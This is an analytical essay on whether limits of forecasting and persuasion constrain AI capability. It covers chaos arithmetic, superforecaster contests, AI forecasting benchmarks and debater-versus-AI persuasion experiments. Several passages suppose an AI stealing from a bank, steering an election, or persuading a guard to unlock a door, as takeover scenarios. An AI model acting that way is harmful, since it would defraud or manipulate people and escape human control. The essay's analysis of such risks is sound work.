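The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that the limits of prediction also limit intelligence. Sotala (2016) quotes him at length in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. Lawrence observes that uncertainty grows as one looks further ahead, until extra computing no longer helps. An exact simulation would take far too much computing, and a simplified one contains errors that grow until the forecast is useless. He concludes that greater intelligence can't help anyone choose an action if nobody can predict its consequences.

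The arithmetic behind this is simple for a *chaotic* system, one in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a weather forecaster's error doubles every day. If it starts at *e*, then after *t* days it is *e* · 2ᵗ. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some larger value, *E*, which happens after

*t* = log₂(*E* ÷ *e*) days

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides *e* by 1,000, which adds log₂1,000, or about ten days, to *t*. Another 1,000-fold improvement adds only ten more days. A clock's error, by contrast, grows by the same amount each day. In the table, the forecaster starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and the clock gains one second a day.

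| Precision | Days until the forecast is 3 degrees out | Days until the clock is a minute out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 60 |
| 1,000 times better | 15 | 60,000 |
| 1,000,000 times better | 25 | 60,000,000 |

To extend the weather forecast from 5 days to a year, the forecaster would have to measure about 10¹⁰⁸ times more precisely. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A cleverer forecaster could build a better model or find which measurements matter most, but she couldn't change how fast the errors double. Real weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

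Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence is a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on a certain date. The best entrants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the subjects, but they outperformed professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports.

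The contest used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25, about what someone would score by always giving the right answer a probability of 65%. The other entrants scored 0.37, equivalent to about 57%. In the second year the superforecasters' score fell to 0.07, equivalent to about 81%, though easier questions could explain some of the drop.

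Sotala also reports that the superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead better than the other entrants did 100 days ahead. (The Hindustan Times, citing a 2015 paper, reports that they did as well at 300 days as the others did at 60.) If errors about politics doubled every day, as in the weather example, those 200 extra days would have required starting errors 2²⁰⁰ times smaller. The superforecasters can't have had that advantage, since they mostly read the same news as the others. Either errors about politics grow far more slowly, or the other entrants made poor use of what they knew.

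This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters were far from the limit in 2011, but the superforecasters themselves may have been close to it. Sotala gives a reason to expect more room for improvement. Klein, who interviewed the fire commanders, found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, and he thought the limits of working memory might explain this. A machine could follow many more causes at once and correct its model when a forecast failed. That would help in politics if the extra causes have measurable effects. It wouldn't help with Kahneman and Klein's thought experiment of imagining the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

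A machine can also have power without seeing far ahead. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the whole plan will work only about 12% of the time. If the planner can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the plan 82%. Drivers correct their steering as they go, without predicting every bend in advance. But retrying takes time and money, and a machine that failed in its first attempt to steal from a bank might not get a second. Those who already have power can therefore recover from mistakes more easily, which favours the governments and companies that a new machine would be up against.

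### What the forecasting contests test

Narayanan and Kapoor made two narrow predictions about the limits of AI. They predicted that it won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They also predicted that AI won't far outdo trained people at persuasion, but only when it means persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They believe that much of the error in these tasks can't be removed, and that people are already close to the lowest error possible.

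The AI Futures Project replies that there is no reason for the minimum to lie at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought forecasters could get no better than professional pundits, and someone in 2010 might have said the same of individual superforecasters. The Project still accepts that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have little room left for improvement.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting since then. Professional forecasters beat AI bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, although one of the four results could easily have been chance. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds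 of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The questions included the price of oil and whether a virus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread to people who hadn't been aboard. Some had little to do with elections, and all had to be settled within about four months. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and luck can decide who wins a single contest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had already compared AI's earlier tournament successes to exhibition matches.

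A more direct comparison comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test that includes superforecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right that a new contest would be fairer.

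Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough results to test did worse than the price they had been given. None clearly did better after correcting for the number of forecasters, since luck alone could make about 26 of them look better than the price by the usual 5% standard. AIs and superforecasters may therefore be level on these questions partly because neither can improve much on the price.

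So far these results don't refute the prediction about forecasting. If people were close to the limit, we would expect AI to catch up with them and then stop, so the test will be whether it pulls clearly ahead of well-equipped human teams. AI forecasts are already much cheaper and faster. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

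A forecaster that only watches also has an easier task than one that acts. To steer an election, a machine would need to know what would happen if it ran one advertisement instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when researchers tested it about a year earlier. Experts in the article thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

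Good forecasts can make money, though. FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI's forecast differs from the market's, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September. This is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky and Soares's second premise, except that, as Grace expected, the profits belong to the company.

### What the persuasion experiments test

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

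The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance, and the AI was still more persuasive.

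The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Most of that lead seems to have come from capacity, which let the AI supply more information in the same conversation. The limited AI was still as persuasive as coached champions, which is impressive and may reflect cleverness, knowledge or both. The debaters could presumably have matched the unrestricted AI by copying out an AI's replies, as a chess player can play a program's moves.

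In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. But the canvassers had to work by text, and some of their skill may lie in talking to people face to face.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The persuasion results show that AI can outdo trained people at changing opinions by text, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that giving to charity isn't a good test of their claim, because people often do it willingly. A better test would be whether AI can persuade a guard to unlock a door when he knows he could go to prison for it. Researchers can't ethically put a real guard at that risk, and a guard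 who is told it is only an experiment has much less reason to refuse.
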